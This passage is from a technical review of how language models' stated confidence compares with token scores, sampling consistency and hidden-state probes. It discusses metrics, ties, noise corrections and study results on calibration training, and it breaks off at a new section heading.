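One experiment on TriviaQA supplied models with two correct forms of the same answer, the dataset's main reference and the first alternative on its list of accepted names. Stated confidence was 0.114 higher on average for the main reference, and 0.152 higher when the two strings differed. The main reference was also closer to how the models write, matching the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases, against 18% for the alternative. Stated confidence therefore depends partly on whether a name appears in its usual form.

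The models separated right answers from plausible wrong ones only weakly. The correct reference answer got 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The two got the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. On TriviaQA, the wrong answer got 0.019 more confidence on average when the correct answer was in its alternative form. The test was hard, because the models themselves answered only 23.6% of the questions with an available plausible wrong answer correctly. Clearly unsuitable answers, taken from other questions, got an average confidence of 0.183, so stated confidence does depend on the answer.

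When a model had answered a question incorrectly, it assigned its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as it assigned the correct reference answer. The prompt did not say who had written the answer, so the higher confidence may only reflect that the answer matched the model's own belief. Chat models also state more confidence in an answer shown as their own than in the same answer shown as the user's, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, as cited by Kim and Kang.

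### Matching the measurement before and after training

Kim and Kang turn their results into a checklist for comparing stated confidence with token scores. They trained no models, but each item also implies a rule for comparisons before and after calibration training.

| What to report | Rule for comparing two versions of a model |
|---|---|
| Prompt and decoding method that produced the answer | Use the same ones for both versions |
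| Answer string that was scored | Score the string that the stated confidence and the label refer to |
| Full text before the answer, including the chat template | Read both token scores after the same text |
| Way of combining token probabilities | Use the same formula |
| Correctness rule and answer format | Grade both versions by the same rule |
| A ranking metric beside ECE, and the bins ECE uses | Report both metrics for both versions, with the same bins |
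| Paired intervals for the gap | Resample the same questions for both versions |
| Source and exact wording of any supplied answer | Supply the same string to both versions |

The questions need the same wording in every measurement being compared, because rewording can shift confidence. Measurements of sampling consistency also need the same number of samples, the same temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is) and the same test for whether two answers agree.

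Published studies differ in whether they measure the internal signal under a prompt that asks for confidence. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 studies and found that the context was fully stated for 11 of 15 methods. Six of those 11 used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five used one that did. Kim and Kang selected the studies rather than sampling the field, so these counts don't show how common each practice is.

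Identical prompts don't guarantee a fair comparison, because two models can respond differently to the same text. The short-guess instruction raised the token score's AUROC by 0.060 for Mistral-7B and by 0.225 for Qwen2.5-7B. In base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, the whole context shift was smaller (0.140 under ECE and 0.137 under AUROC). This comparison covers different questions because many base-model replies were unusable. Still, it suggests that training can change how much a token score depends on its context.

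Calibration training could do the same, especially if it uses a prompt the original model has never seen. Researchers should therefore measure both the original and trained models under the training prompt and at least one other. If the gap shrinks under all of them, the change is less likely to be an effect of one format. If it shrinks only under the training prompt, the improvement may still be real, but only for that prompt.

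Kim and Kang argue that no context is neutral and that the choice of context should depend on the use. For instance, a system that uses token scores to decide whether to show its own answers should read those scores under the prompt that produced the answers.

### Each model's own answers and a fixed set

Fine-tuning also changes what the model answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly said that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. After ordinary fine-tuning, it said that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70. Because the two scores are for different answers, we can learn little from comparing them about how the model's confidence in either answer changed.

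The study fine-tuned six models on translation, question answering and maths, and followed 12 internal confidence scores based on token probabilities or agreement among outputs. It measured how well each score ranked a model's own outputs by quality before and after training. Across 216 combinations of model, task and score, the ranking got worse in 112 (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). Some of this change may have occurred because the models often weren't really doing the task before fine-tuning. Between the first and last rounds of training, the ranking got worse in 110 combinations, but only two of these declines were significant. Still, the results support the earlier warning that fine-tuning can change the internal signal.

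Testing each version of the model on its own answers shows how well the two signals agree on the answers its users will see. But the gap might shrink after training only because the answers changed. If the model replaces answers that had low token scores with ones that have high scores, its token scores can rise toward its stated confidence even if that confidence stays the same.

If the original and trained models rate the same fixed set of question-and-answer pairs, with the same labels, any change in the gap must come from the confidence signals. But fixed answers are rarely neutral. If they come from the original model, the trained model may give them lower token scores just because it would have answered differently, much as the answers in Kim and Kang's study scored lower outside the context that produced them.

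The remedy is to collect answers from both versions and have each version score both sets. If the gap shrinks on both sets, the change is unlikely to be due to which version wrote the answers. Questions that both versions answer identically offer another check, although they are probably easier than the rest.

If the gap shrinks on each model's own answers but not on the fixed sets, most of the change probably comes from the new answers. If it shrinks only on the fixed sets, the signals have moved closer on the same answers, but the trained model's new answers have brought new mismatches. Either signal can move, so researchers need to report the level of each as well as the difference.

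### Putting a number on "I think"

Models often express confidence in phrases such as "I think", which researchers must convert to numbers before comparing them with an internal signal. One option is to use the numbers people assign to such phrases. In one survey, the median for "likely" was 70%. But a model may consistently use a phrase differently from how people do.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, assigned each confidence phrase a value equal to the accuracy of the answers that contained it. If a model is right in 80% of the answers where it writes "fairly certain", the phrase's value is 80%. These values measure accuracy rather than the model's internal confidence. Their calibration error, averaged over seven models, was 8% on new questions from the same dataset and 18% on other datasets.

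Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, replaced accuracy with sampling consistency. They asked models for brief answers with at most one hedge per sentence, then sampled 20 more responses to each question. A second model judged whether each response was consistent with the original sentence, counting unclear cases as half. The marker internal confidence of a phrase is the average consistency of the sentences that contain it:

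marker internal confidence = (sum of the consistencies of sentences with the phrase) / (number of such sentences)

For example, if "I think" appears in three sentences with consistencies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, its value is 0.7. In practice, Liu and Cohan used only phrases that appeared at least ten times.

Across 13 models and 11 datasets, each phrase's value carried over fairly well to new questions from the same dataset. It differed from the consistency of new sentences containing the phrase by an average of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the values came from a different dataset, the average difference was larger for every model, at 0.12 to 0.29.

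For Qwen3-32B, "likely" corresponded to 0.57 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and 0.96 on SciQ. "Possibly" corresponded to 0.86 on SciQ, while "probably" corresponded to only 0.58 on SimpleQA. Within SimpleQA, six common hedges fell between 0.50 and 0.61, and "might" had the highest value. Much of what a hedge seems to convey therefore reflects the difficulty of the dataset.

For most models, the order of the phrases was more stable across datasets when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase of its own. With it included, the average rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. Without it, the correlation fell for 11 models, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These models distinguish hedged from unhedged sentences more reliably than they distinguish one hedge from another.

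The prompt may have contributed to this, because it told models to convey uncertainty by hedging. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, even though its sampled answers agreed completely. Without that instruction, it might have left out the hedge.

Marker internal confidence is also limited as a test of residual disagreement. It sets a phrase's value to the average of the internal signal, so the value and the signal match on average in the data used to compute it, however badly the model uses the phrase. If "likely" goes with a consistency of 0.9 before calibration training and 0.6 afterwards, recomputing the value each time gives an average gap of zero both times. Researchers should therefore compute the values on one set of questions and test them on another. Applying the original model's values to the trained model then shows whether the phrases have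 changed meaning, while recomputing them for the trained model shows whether it uses its new vocabulary consistently.

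## Do stated and internal confidence vary together question by question?

A model's stated confidence can be calibrated and still have no relation to its internal signal. Suppose a trained model answers 50 questions on topic X and 50 on topic Y. In each topic, its internal signal is 90% on half of the questions and 50% on the other half. This signal is calibrated, since 45 of the 50 high-signal answers and 25 of the 50 low-signal answers are right. The model gets 40 questions right on X and 30 on Y, and it has learned to state 80% confidence for every answer about X and 60% for every answer about Y, so its stated confidence is also calibrated.

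| Topic | Internal signal | Stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 80% | 25 of 25 |
| X | 50% | 80% | 15 of 25 |
| Y | 90% | 60% | 20 of 25 |
| Y | 50% | 60% | 10 of 25 |

In total, 40 of the 50 answers about X are right and 30 of the 50 about Y, so the stated confidence has a calibration error of zero. Its correlation with the internal signal is also zero, because each stated number goes with an equal mix of high and low signals. A user who reads "80%" can't tell whether the answer comes from the group that is always right or the group that is right 60% of the time, but the internal signal separates the two.

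A model that always stated 70% would have a Brier score of 0.21. The topic-based report improves this by 0.01, to 0.20, and the internal signal improves it by 0.04, to 0.17. Combining the two gives a score of 0.16.

Recalibrating real models' stated confidence after the fact can also lower ECE without making it better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted a curve that converts each stated level into the accuracy observed at that level, without changing the order of the levels. This cut the ECE from 0.16–0.27, depending on the model, to 0.005–0.032. But the AUROC of stated confidence was only 0.53–0.60, compared with 0.63–0.75 for a calibrated token score, and no order-preserving curve can close that gap. Calibration training can do more than apply such a curve, but we can't tell from a low ECE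 alone whether it has.

### Rank correlation

The most common item-level statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each confidence value with its rank among the questions and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. Because it uses only ranks, it suits signals on different scales, where a token score of 0.6 needn't mean the same thing as a stated 60%, but it ignores differences in level. A low value may mean that the two signals rank the questions differently, but it can also come from ties or noise.

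Ties are common because models state a few round numbers. If the internal signal has no ties, the highest possible correlation is about

√(1 − Σ sᵢ³)

where sᵢ is the share of answers with each stated value. A model that states 95% on half of its answers and 70% on the rest can reach 0.87 at best. If it states 95% on nine answers in ten, the ceiling drops to 0.52. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, ran into an extreme case, in which Gemma 4 31B stated 100 for more than 98% of its answers to a set of hard exam questions. The ceiling there is below 0.25.

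A model that hits such a ceiling still fails its users, because they can't separate most of the questions by its numbers. But this fault differs from that of a model whose numbers vary widely and rank the questions wrongly, and training may fix one without the other. A textbook shortcut for calculating the rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a question's two ranks and n is the number of questions, is valid only without ties. If a model states the same number every time, the shortcut gives 0.5, although the correlation is undefined.

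The internal signal can also cluster in a narrow range. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on a single option in multiple-choice questions. The token score is then almost constant across questions, which leaves little ranking for the stated confidence to match. A low correlation then reflects the token score as much as the stated confidence, so it makes sense to try sampling consistency or a probe instead.

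Sampling noise in the measured internal confidence pulls its correlation with stated confidence toward zero. If a model repeats its answer with probability p, the standard error of the rate measured from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.11 for 20 samples at p = 0.5. Two questions with the same true rate of 50% can therefore have measured rates of 40% and 60%. Suppose the internal signal in the invented example is the true rate of repeating the answer, and a better model states exactly that rate, 90% or 50%, on every question. The Pearson correlation between its stated confidence and the measured rate would still be 0.91 with 20 samples, 0.84 with ten and 0.74 with five.

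Researchers can estimate how much noise lowers the correlation by measuring the reliability of both confidence scores. For internal confidence, they can split the samples in half and check how well the halves agree. For stated confidence, they can ask the model several times and compare its answers. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the noise-free correlation. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, an observed correlation of 0.45 becomes 0.60. The correction matters when comparing a model before and after training, because if its answers become more consistent on every question, its internal confidence varies less between questions. The observed correlation can then fall even if the model reports its uncertainty as well as before.

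Small question sets also add sampling error. A correlation near zero measured on 200 questions has a standard error of about 0.07. Researchers need roughly 1,800 questions for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correlation from 0.34 to 0.42 at the 5% significance level. They need fewer if both versions answer the same questions.

### Within topics, and within right and wrong answers

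A high correlation between stated confidence and the internal signal can come entirely from differences between topics. In a modified version of the invented example, X has 40 high-signal questions and 10 low-signal ones, and Y has the reverse. If the model still states one number per topic, the correlation is 0.60, even though stated confidence doesn't vary within either topic.

Computing the correlation separately within each topic, or first subtracting the topic's average from both stated and internal confidence, controls for topic. A positive correlation then can't be explained by differences between the labeled topics, but it could still come from differences within them. For example, a model that states less confidence whenever a question contains a rare name would pass a test that groups questions by school subject.

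When researchers control difficulty, they can group questions by difficulty instead of topic. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) used two perceptual tasks, comparing contrasts and categorizing shapes, and sorted the trials into bins of equal stimulus strength. Within the bins, a confidence score computed from the model's answer logits (the raw scores behind its token probabilities) still predicted which answers were right, with odds ratios of 2.02 and 1.23, so the score reflected more than stimulus difficulty. The same design would work for verbalized confidence.

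Researchers can also split the answers by correctness and check for a correlation within each group. Both signals tend to be higher on right answers, which is enough to make them correlate across all answers. If they also correlate among the wrong answers, the model states more confidence in the errors it is internally more confident about. Faithful reporting of the model's own uncertainty would produce this pattern, which is hard to explain by knowledge of what is true alone.

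A low or negative correlation after this split is harder to interpret, because two signals that carry separate information about correctness will usually be negatively correlated within each group, even if neither affects the other. In the original example, the overall correlation is zero, but it is −0.04 among the right answers and −0.32 among the wrong ones. Every high-signal answer about X was right, so a wrong answer with 80% stated confidence must have a low signal.

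### Does the internal signal add information?

The added-information test predicts correctness from stated confidence alone, then from stated confidence and the internal signal together, and checks whether the second prediction is better on new questions. Researchers normally use logistic regression, but in the invented example simple addition works:

chance of being right = stated confidence + internal signal − 70%

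For a high-signal question about X, this gives 80% + 90% − 70% = 100%. Adding the internal signal lowers the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.16, so the model's stated confidence leaves out useful information. As derived earlier, the model's usable internal signals would add nothing to an optimal report.

A signal's performance alone is a poor guide to how much it improves another signal. In the shape task of *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, the logit-based score had an AUROC of 0.815 and stimulus strength had 0.908, but combining them gave 0.922. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) added stated confidence to a score based on the geometry of the model's reasoning. For a Gemini model on medical questions, stated confidence alone had a fairly good AUROC of 0.751 but raised the other score's AUROC by only 0.002. For a Claude model on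 hard exam questions, adding it raised the AUROC by 0.112.

Kumaran applied the test to stated confidence and token scores in four models that answered without reasoning first (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3). The models answered multiple-choice questions from two datasets and rated their confidence in a separate step, in words and as a number. The token score was the probability of the chosen option, recalibrated on other questions. Its AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the two kinds of stated confidence. In regressions of correctness on all three measures, the token score alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation. The stated ratings added a median of about 2% to what the token score explained.

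Kumaran also used linear regression to remove from the verbal rating whatever the token score could predict, then tested how well the remainder separated correct from incorrect answers. Its median AUROC was 0.49, about chance. Removing the verbal rating from the token score in the same way left a remainder with an AUROC of 0.69.

The part of stated confidence that the token score didn't explain still predicted what the models did later. In a later step, the models were given their earlier answers and had to choose between giving them to a user and saying "I don't know". The unexplained part predicted this choice with a median AUROC of 0.64. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. This conclusion depends on the token score capturing nearly all the evidence about correctness that stated confidence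 contains, which is plausible for a single-letter answer without reasoning.

It is less plausible for reasoning models, where stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of the seven combinations of model and dataset with token scores. A token score read after written reasoning may only reflect the conclusion that reasoning reached. If the score adds nothing for a model trained with RLCR, it may simply have been a poor choice of internal signal.

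Kumaran's study did not include calibration training, so its results are a baseline. They suggest that stated confidence often leaves out plenty of internal information that training could teach the models to include.

A positive result on the test can also be an artefact of how researchers fit the regression. If accuracy doesn't rise in a straight line with stated confidence but the regression assumes it does, the internal signal may improve the fit only by correcting for the curve. Fitting a separate accuracy for each stated value avoids this. Noise in the stated number can also produce a false positive, because two noisy readings of the same quantity predict better together than either does alone. Averaging several stated numbers before running the test reduces this noise and shows whether the internal signal still adds anything.

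The test can also miss a real disagreement. If a model repeats the same wrong answers every time but has learned to state low confidence in them, its sampling consistency may add nothing to the prediction of correctness, even though the two signals differ widely. Predicting stated confidence instead of correctness helps here because it directly shows what stated confidence depends on. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) regressed stated confidence on six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, then measured how much adding the model's internal activations improved the prediction.

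### Counting the large gaps

For individual users, the questions with the largest gaps may matter more than a correlation. Researchers can put both signals on the same scale and count the questions where they differ by more than, say, 25 points. In the invented example, the average signed gap is zero, but stated confidence differs from the internal signal by 30 points on half the questions.

Average gaps can hide such cases. *Direct Confidence Alignment* reports that after training with its method, Gemma's stated confidence differed from its token score by only 5.0 points on average. The standard deviation of the gap was 13.8 points, so some gaps must have been large. For example, gaps of 43 points on 12% of the questions and none on the rest would produce roughly these two figures.

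However, the count of large gaps is easy to game. A model that always stated 70% in the invented example would be exactly 20 points off on every question, so with a 25-point cutoff it would have no large gaps and would look better than the topic-based report, despite containing less information. Noise also creates some large gaps. If a model's true rate of repeating an answer is 50%, about 4% of measurements with 20 samples will be off by 25 points or more.

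The main advantage of this method is that someone can read the questions it finds. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) describe GPT-4 answering a question about where "you" met your best friend since kindergarten. The model chose "School" with a probability of 0.99, but the certainty it expressed corresponded to only 0.20. "School" is clearly the best option, but nobody could know the true answer from the question. The two signals may have differed because the probability reflected how "School" compared with the other options, while the stated certainty reflected whether the answer could be known.

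### What studies have found

Kumar and colleagues used the term "confidence-probability alignment" for the correlation between stated and internal confidence. They derived internal confidence from the probability of the chosen option in multiple-choice questions. To measure stated confidence, they used a separate prompt that presented the answer as some language model's and asked how certain the answer was, on a six-step scale from "very certain" to "very uncertain". GPT-4's rank correlations on five datasets ranged from 0.35 to 0.47, averaging 0.42. Correlations for an older GPT-3 model trained with human feedback ranged from 0.25 to 0.40, and those for the original GPT-3 were near zero.

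Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, showed how much averaging can inflate the correlation between stated and internal confidence. They asked four models to mark short factual answers "certain" or "uncertain" and compared these labels with the average log probability of each answer's tokens. For ChatGPT on Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches, the rank correlation was 0.22. The highest possible value was about 0.71, because there were only two labels and 21% of answers were marked uncertain. When the researchers sorted the questions by token probability, divided them into ten equal bins and correlated the bin averages, the correlation rose to 0.95. Averaging removes noise, but it also hides any disagreement between the two measures across questions in the same bin.

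In a larger study, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found weaker agreement than Kumar and colleagues did for GPT-4. They tested 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, most with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice tasks. The models answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 in one reply, and internal confidence was again the probability of the chosen option. Within each combination of model, task and prompt, the Pearson correlation across questions averaged 0.135.

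Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 when they compared the averages of these combinations instead of individual questions. Much of this correlation arose because instruction-tuned models were high on both signals and base models were lower on both. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between averages was −0.005.

Their study also confirms that models can do better on one measure of agreement and worse on another. Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher item-level correlation than base models (0.172 against 0.118), a difference just short of statistical significance, but their ECE was much worse (0.287 against 0.191). Across 363 combinations, those with more varied stated scores tended to have higher correlations but larger gaps between the two signals. Newer models weren't consistently better. The correlation averaged 0.34 for Qwen2.5 and 0.22 for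 Qwen3, whose stated scores varied less.

Even a high correlation needs careful interpretation. In one task, models had to pick which altered version of a film or band name was a joke. Their accuracy was low, but their stated and internal confidence agreed closely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence may have followed how familiar the names looked. If so, the stated number and the token score could have responded separately to the same surface feature, without either reflecting the other.

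For open-ended questions, Zhang and colleagues measured internal confidence using semantic entropy, which is related to sampling consistency. They sampled five responses, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated how spread out the responses were across the groups. Across ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlation with stated confidence averaged 0.40 on TriviaQA but only 0.08 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. The prompts included example answers with random confidence scores, which may have encouraged the models to treat the scores as arbitrary. Entropy estimates from only five samples are also noisy.

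In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) reports little to no correlation between stated and internal confidence in the two models it tested. The table lists the item-level results, all from models without calibration training. All are rank correlations except those from Zhang and colleagues.

| Study | Models and task | Internal signal | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
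| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4, multiple choice | Token score | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| Ni and colleagues | Four models, short answers | Token score | 0.13 to 0.38 |
| *Direct Confidence Alignment* | Three open models, multiple choice | Token score | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 open models, multiple choice | Token score | 0.135 on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten open models, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.15 to 0.59 |
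| Zhang and colleagues | The same ten, CoQA | Semantic entropy | −0.02 to 0.25 |
| *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* | Two models, ratings of single tokens | Token probability | −0.14 to 0.13 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Small Qwen2.5 models | Probe | 0.09 |

Recent studies report lower agreement than was found for GPT-4, but they tested much smaller models than today's best and asked for confidence differently, so they don't show that agreement has declined. Outsiders can't access the token probabilities of many widely used commercial models, so there is little comparable evidence on them.

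The limited evidence often compares stated confidence with correctness rather than with internal confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to identify the author of a text by age. Stated confidence had a significant positive correlation with correctness in only one model, Claude Fable 5, where the correlation was 0.12. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence had a standard deviation of 5.2 points around a mean of 88, which left little variation to correlate with any other measure. The task is unusual, and models may be better at judging their answers to factual questions.

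### Before and after calibration training

Few studies report item-level agreement between stated and internal confidence both before and after calibration training. Most report only ECE, Brier scores and AUROC, which do not measure internal confidence.

*Direct Confidence Alignment* is an exception, and its average results were mixed, as described earlier. Gemma's rank correlation rose on all four datasets, including the two it wasn't trained on (from 0.32 to 0.39 and from 0.41 to 0.51). Llama's correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.24 on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension dataset that was part of its training. The study doesn't test whether these changes are larger than chance would produce, or whether the agreement holds within topics.

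Other before-and-after results don't show whether stated and internal confidence vary together question by question. Yax and colleagues found that the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after, but the first figure is for verbalized confidence and the second is for a trained probe. How closely the probe's confidence follows answer consistency depends on how familiar the questions are.

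*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence level based on ten of its own sampled answers to each question, from 5% if none were right to 95% if all were. The preregistered plan excluded every question where the most common answer was wrong, which removed most of the low targets. That version failed, but a revised one succeeded. The study judged both versions by how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A model can also improve on this measure by learning which kinds of question it gets wrong.

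## Can a probe find uncertainty that the model does not state?

Token scores and repeated samples capture a model's uncertainty only to the extent that it affects the output. Researchers can use a probe to look for uncertainty earlier, in the hidden states. They usually train confidence probes to predict whether an answer is correct, so a probe can flag a wrong answer that the model repeats every time, which sampling consistency can't do. Once trained, the probe needs only the hidden states from a single response.

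### Building a probe

To build a probe, researchers run the model on several thousand questions with known answers. They mark each response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and save the hidden state h at one layer and one token. The probe turns h into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimize the log loss, which is −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. An output of 0.8 costs 0.22 if the answer is right and 1.61 if it is wrong. Like the squared penalty in RLCR, the log loss is lowest on average when p equals the true chance of being right, so fitting pushes the probe toward calibration. The language model's own weights stay the same.

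The token position limits what a probe can detect. At the end of the question, every answer the model might sample shares one hidden state, so the probe has to give them all the same value. If the probe reads a token after the answer instead, its value can differ between answers. For a fair comparison with stated confidence, the probe should read a position where the model has the same text in context as when it states its confidence.

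Researchers should test the probe on questions that were not used to train it. If each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can almost always perfectly fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 examples, so its score on the training data means little. All responses to one question should go in the same set because their hidden states are similar. Researchers also need a third set of questions for choosing the layer and position. Otherwise, they may pick whichever combination happened to do best on the test set.

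### Ruling out simpler explanations

A probe can predict correctness by recognizing the topic. In the earlier invented example, the model was right on 80% of questions about X and 60% of questions about Y. A probe that detected only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.62, although it couldn't give different scores to any two questions about X.

Shuffling the labels is the most common control. Researchers randomly assign the right and wrong labels to responses, then fit and test a new probe. If it still scores above chance, something is wrong with the procedure, such as overlap between the training and test questions. But this control can't detect a probe that only recognizes topics. Shuffling also breaks the link between topic and correctness, so a topic probe would fall to chance just as a genuine confidence probe would.

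Testing on held-out topics is more informative. If a probe fitted on history and biology also works on law, it can't be relying only on which of its training topics are hard. It may still rely on cues that the topics share, such as rare names or long questions. To help check for this, researchers compare the probe with a text-only baseline, a second classifier trained to predict the model's correctness from the words of the question. If the two perform equally well, the result is ambiguous, since the text may itself reveal where the model is unsure. A clear advantage for the probe suggests that the hidden states contain information the baseline didn't get from the text.

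The strictest control compares right and wrong answers to the same question. Topic and difficulty are then identical, so a probe can distinguish the answers only by using information specific to each response.

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information when it states its confidence. To test this, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the stated number changes.

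### A forecaster's stated probabilities

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compares probes with stated confidence in Eternis-Forecaster 8B (EF-8B), a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events. The model reads a question and a set of retrieved articles, reasons, and gives a short answer with a probability. It was right about 37% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged about 50%.

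The researchers tried all 36 layers, seven positions and three ways of combining hidden states across tokens. They chose a covariance probe at layer 21. This probe uses how features of the hidden states vary together over the prompt and the reasoning. They also tested probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, which had no training for this forecasting task.

| Model and questions | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
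|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B, standard test set | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| EF-8B, Sky Sports news | not reported | not reported | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| EF-8B, Al Jazeera news | not reported | 0.587 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

On the standard test set, the EF-8B probe and the stated probability separated right from wrong answers about equally well, but the probe was much better calibrated. The whole difference in calibration could be due to scale. When EF-8B stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Replacing 93% with 70% and 75% with 44% would correct both errors without changing the order of the answers, so AUROC would stay the same. The probe had already learned the right scale from thousands of labelled answers. A fair comparison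 would recalibrate the stated confidence on the same labels, but the study doesn't report this for EF-8B. The probe's scores may also slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers appear to have chosen its layer and position using test-set results.

Equal AUROCs don't show that stated confidence and the probe rank the answers in the same order, either. Suppose there are two right answers, R1 and R2, and two wrong ones, W1 and W2. From most to least confident, stated confidence ranks them R1, W1, R2, W2, while the probe ranks them R2, W2, R1, W1. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but their rank correlation is −0.6. The probe would then reveal a serious disagreement that no rescaling could fix. The study reports neither a rank correlation nor an added-information test for the standard test set, so we can't tell whether the two signals disagree in this way.

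On news from other sources, the probe was still better calibrated, but by a smaller margin. On Al Jazeera questions, its ECE rose to 0.140 and the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587. A change of scale can't explain that fall in AUROC. Without the probe's AUROC on the same questions, we can't tell whether the hidden states still held the missing information.

The evidence is clearer for the two GLM models, whose probes had higher AUROCs than their stated confidence. Some of that advantage could come from leakage, because the probe reads the model's reasoning, which sometimes contains a draft answer or a stated probability. After the researchers removed such cases, GLM-4.5-Air's probe was still ahead by 0.110, with a 95% interval of 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the lead shrank to 0.055 and the interval included zero. Probes fitted to shuffled labels scored near chance, and the length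 of the reasoning didn't explain the result for GLM-4.5-Air.

### What the probe knows before and during reasoning

EF-8B's probes already had an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. At that point they can distinguish only between questions, so most of what the later probe detects may be question difficulty. The retrieved articles are an obvious source of difficulty, since EF-8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when they contained the right answer and roughly 30% of the time when they didn't. The study reports no text-only baseline for EF-8B to show how much of this could be predicted from the prompt's text.

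Stated confidence seems to form early as well. The researchers gave EF-32B, a larger model from the same family, an empty block of reasoning so that it would answer immediately. The confidence it stated without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the confidence it stated after reasoning normally.

The researchers also tested whether EF-8B's stated probability and a probe's output respond to the same evidence. They removed one article at a time from the prompt, or added a misleading one, and recorded how each signal changed. Over 1,792 cases, the sizes of the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.565, and the changes went in the same direction 84% of the time. In 107 cases, removing an article moved the stated probability by more than five points while the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. In 79% of these, the probe's output moved in the same direction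 as the stated probability.

The result suggests that the two confidence signals agree, although the researchers call the probe a lie detector. The stated probability moved with the probe's output, but the written reasoning did not reflect the change.

### Was the forecaster trained to be calibrated?

The gap between EF-8B's probe and its stated confidence is a residual disagreement only if the model had calibration training. The study doesn't specify the reward used to train EF-8B, but it describes the training as based on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which usually rewards correctness alone.

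The prompts, however, suggest that EF-8B did have calibration training. Their scoring rule gives the model −(1 − p)² for a right answer and −1 − p² for a wrong one, where p is its stated probability. This is the RLCR reward minus 1, and subtracting a constant doesn't change which p is best. But the prompts come from a public dataset by Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), who used a reward combining accuracy and the Brier score for a different forecaster, so the rule may have come with the data and played no part in training EF-8B. The study also lists training with calibration rewards as a next step, which suggests that EF-8B hadn't had it. Its results therefore don't establish that internal and stated confidence still disagree after calibration training.

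The same study also tested one model that clearly had calibration training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on maths with DCPO, which scores the answer and the stated confidence separately. They fitted a probe to the hidden state just before the final answer, using 3,999 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and tested it on 580 responses to problems from more recent competitions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, a token score computed over the whole response (95% interval for the difference, 0.023 to 0.109). Stated confidence therefore scored no higher than 0.865.

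Rescaling the stated number can't close a gap in AUROC, so this gap is better evidence of residual disagreement than anything in the forecasting results. The probe also read the hidden state before the model stated its confidence, so the information was available in time. The probe's ECE was slightly worse than that of recalibrated stated confidence (0.143 against 0.125).

The result comes from a single trained model. The test mixed problems from AMC and the much harder AIME, so a probe can gain AUROC just by telling the two contests apart. The paper doesn't report results for each contest separately, or whether combining the probe with stated confidence predicts correctness better than the probe alone.

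### Two directions at right angles

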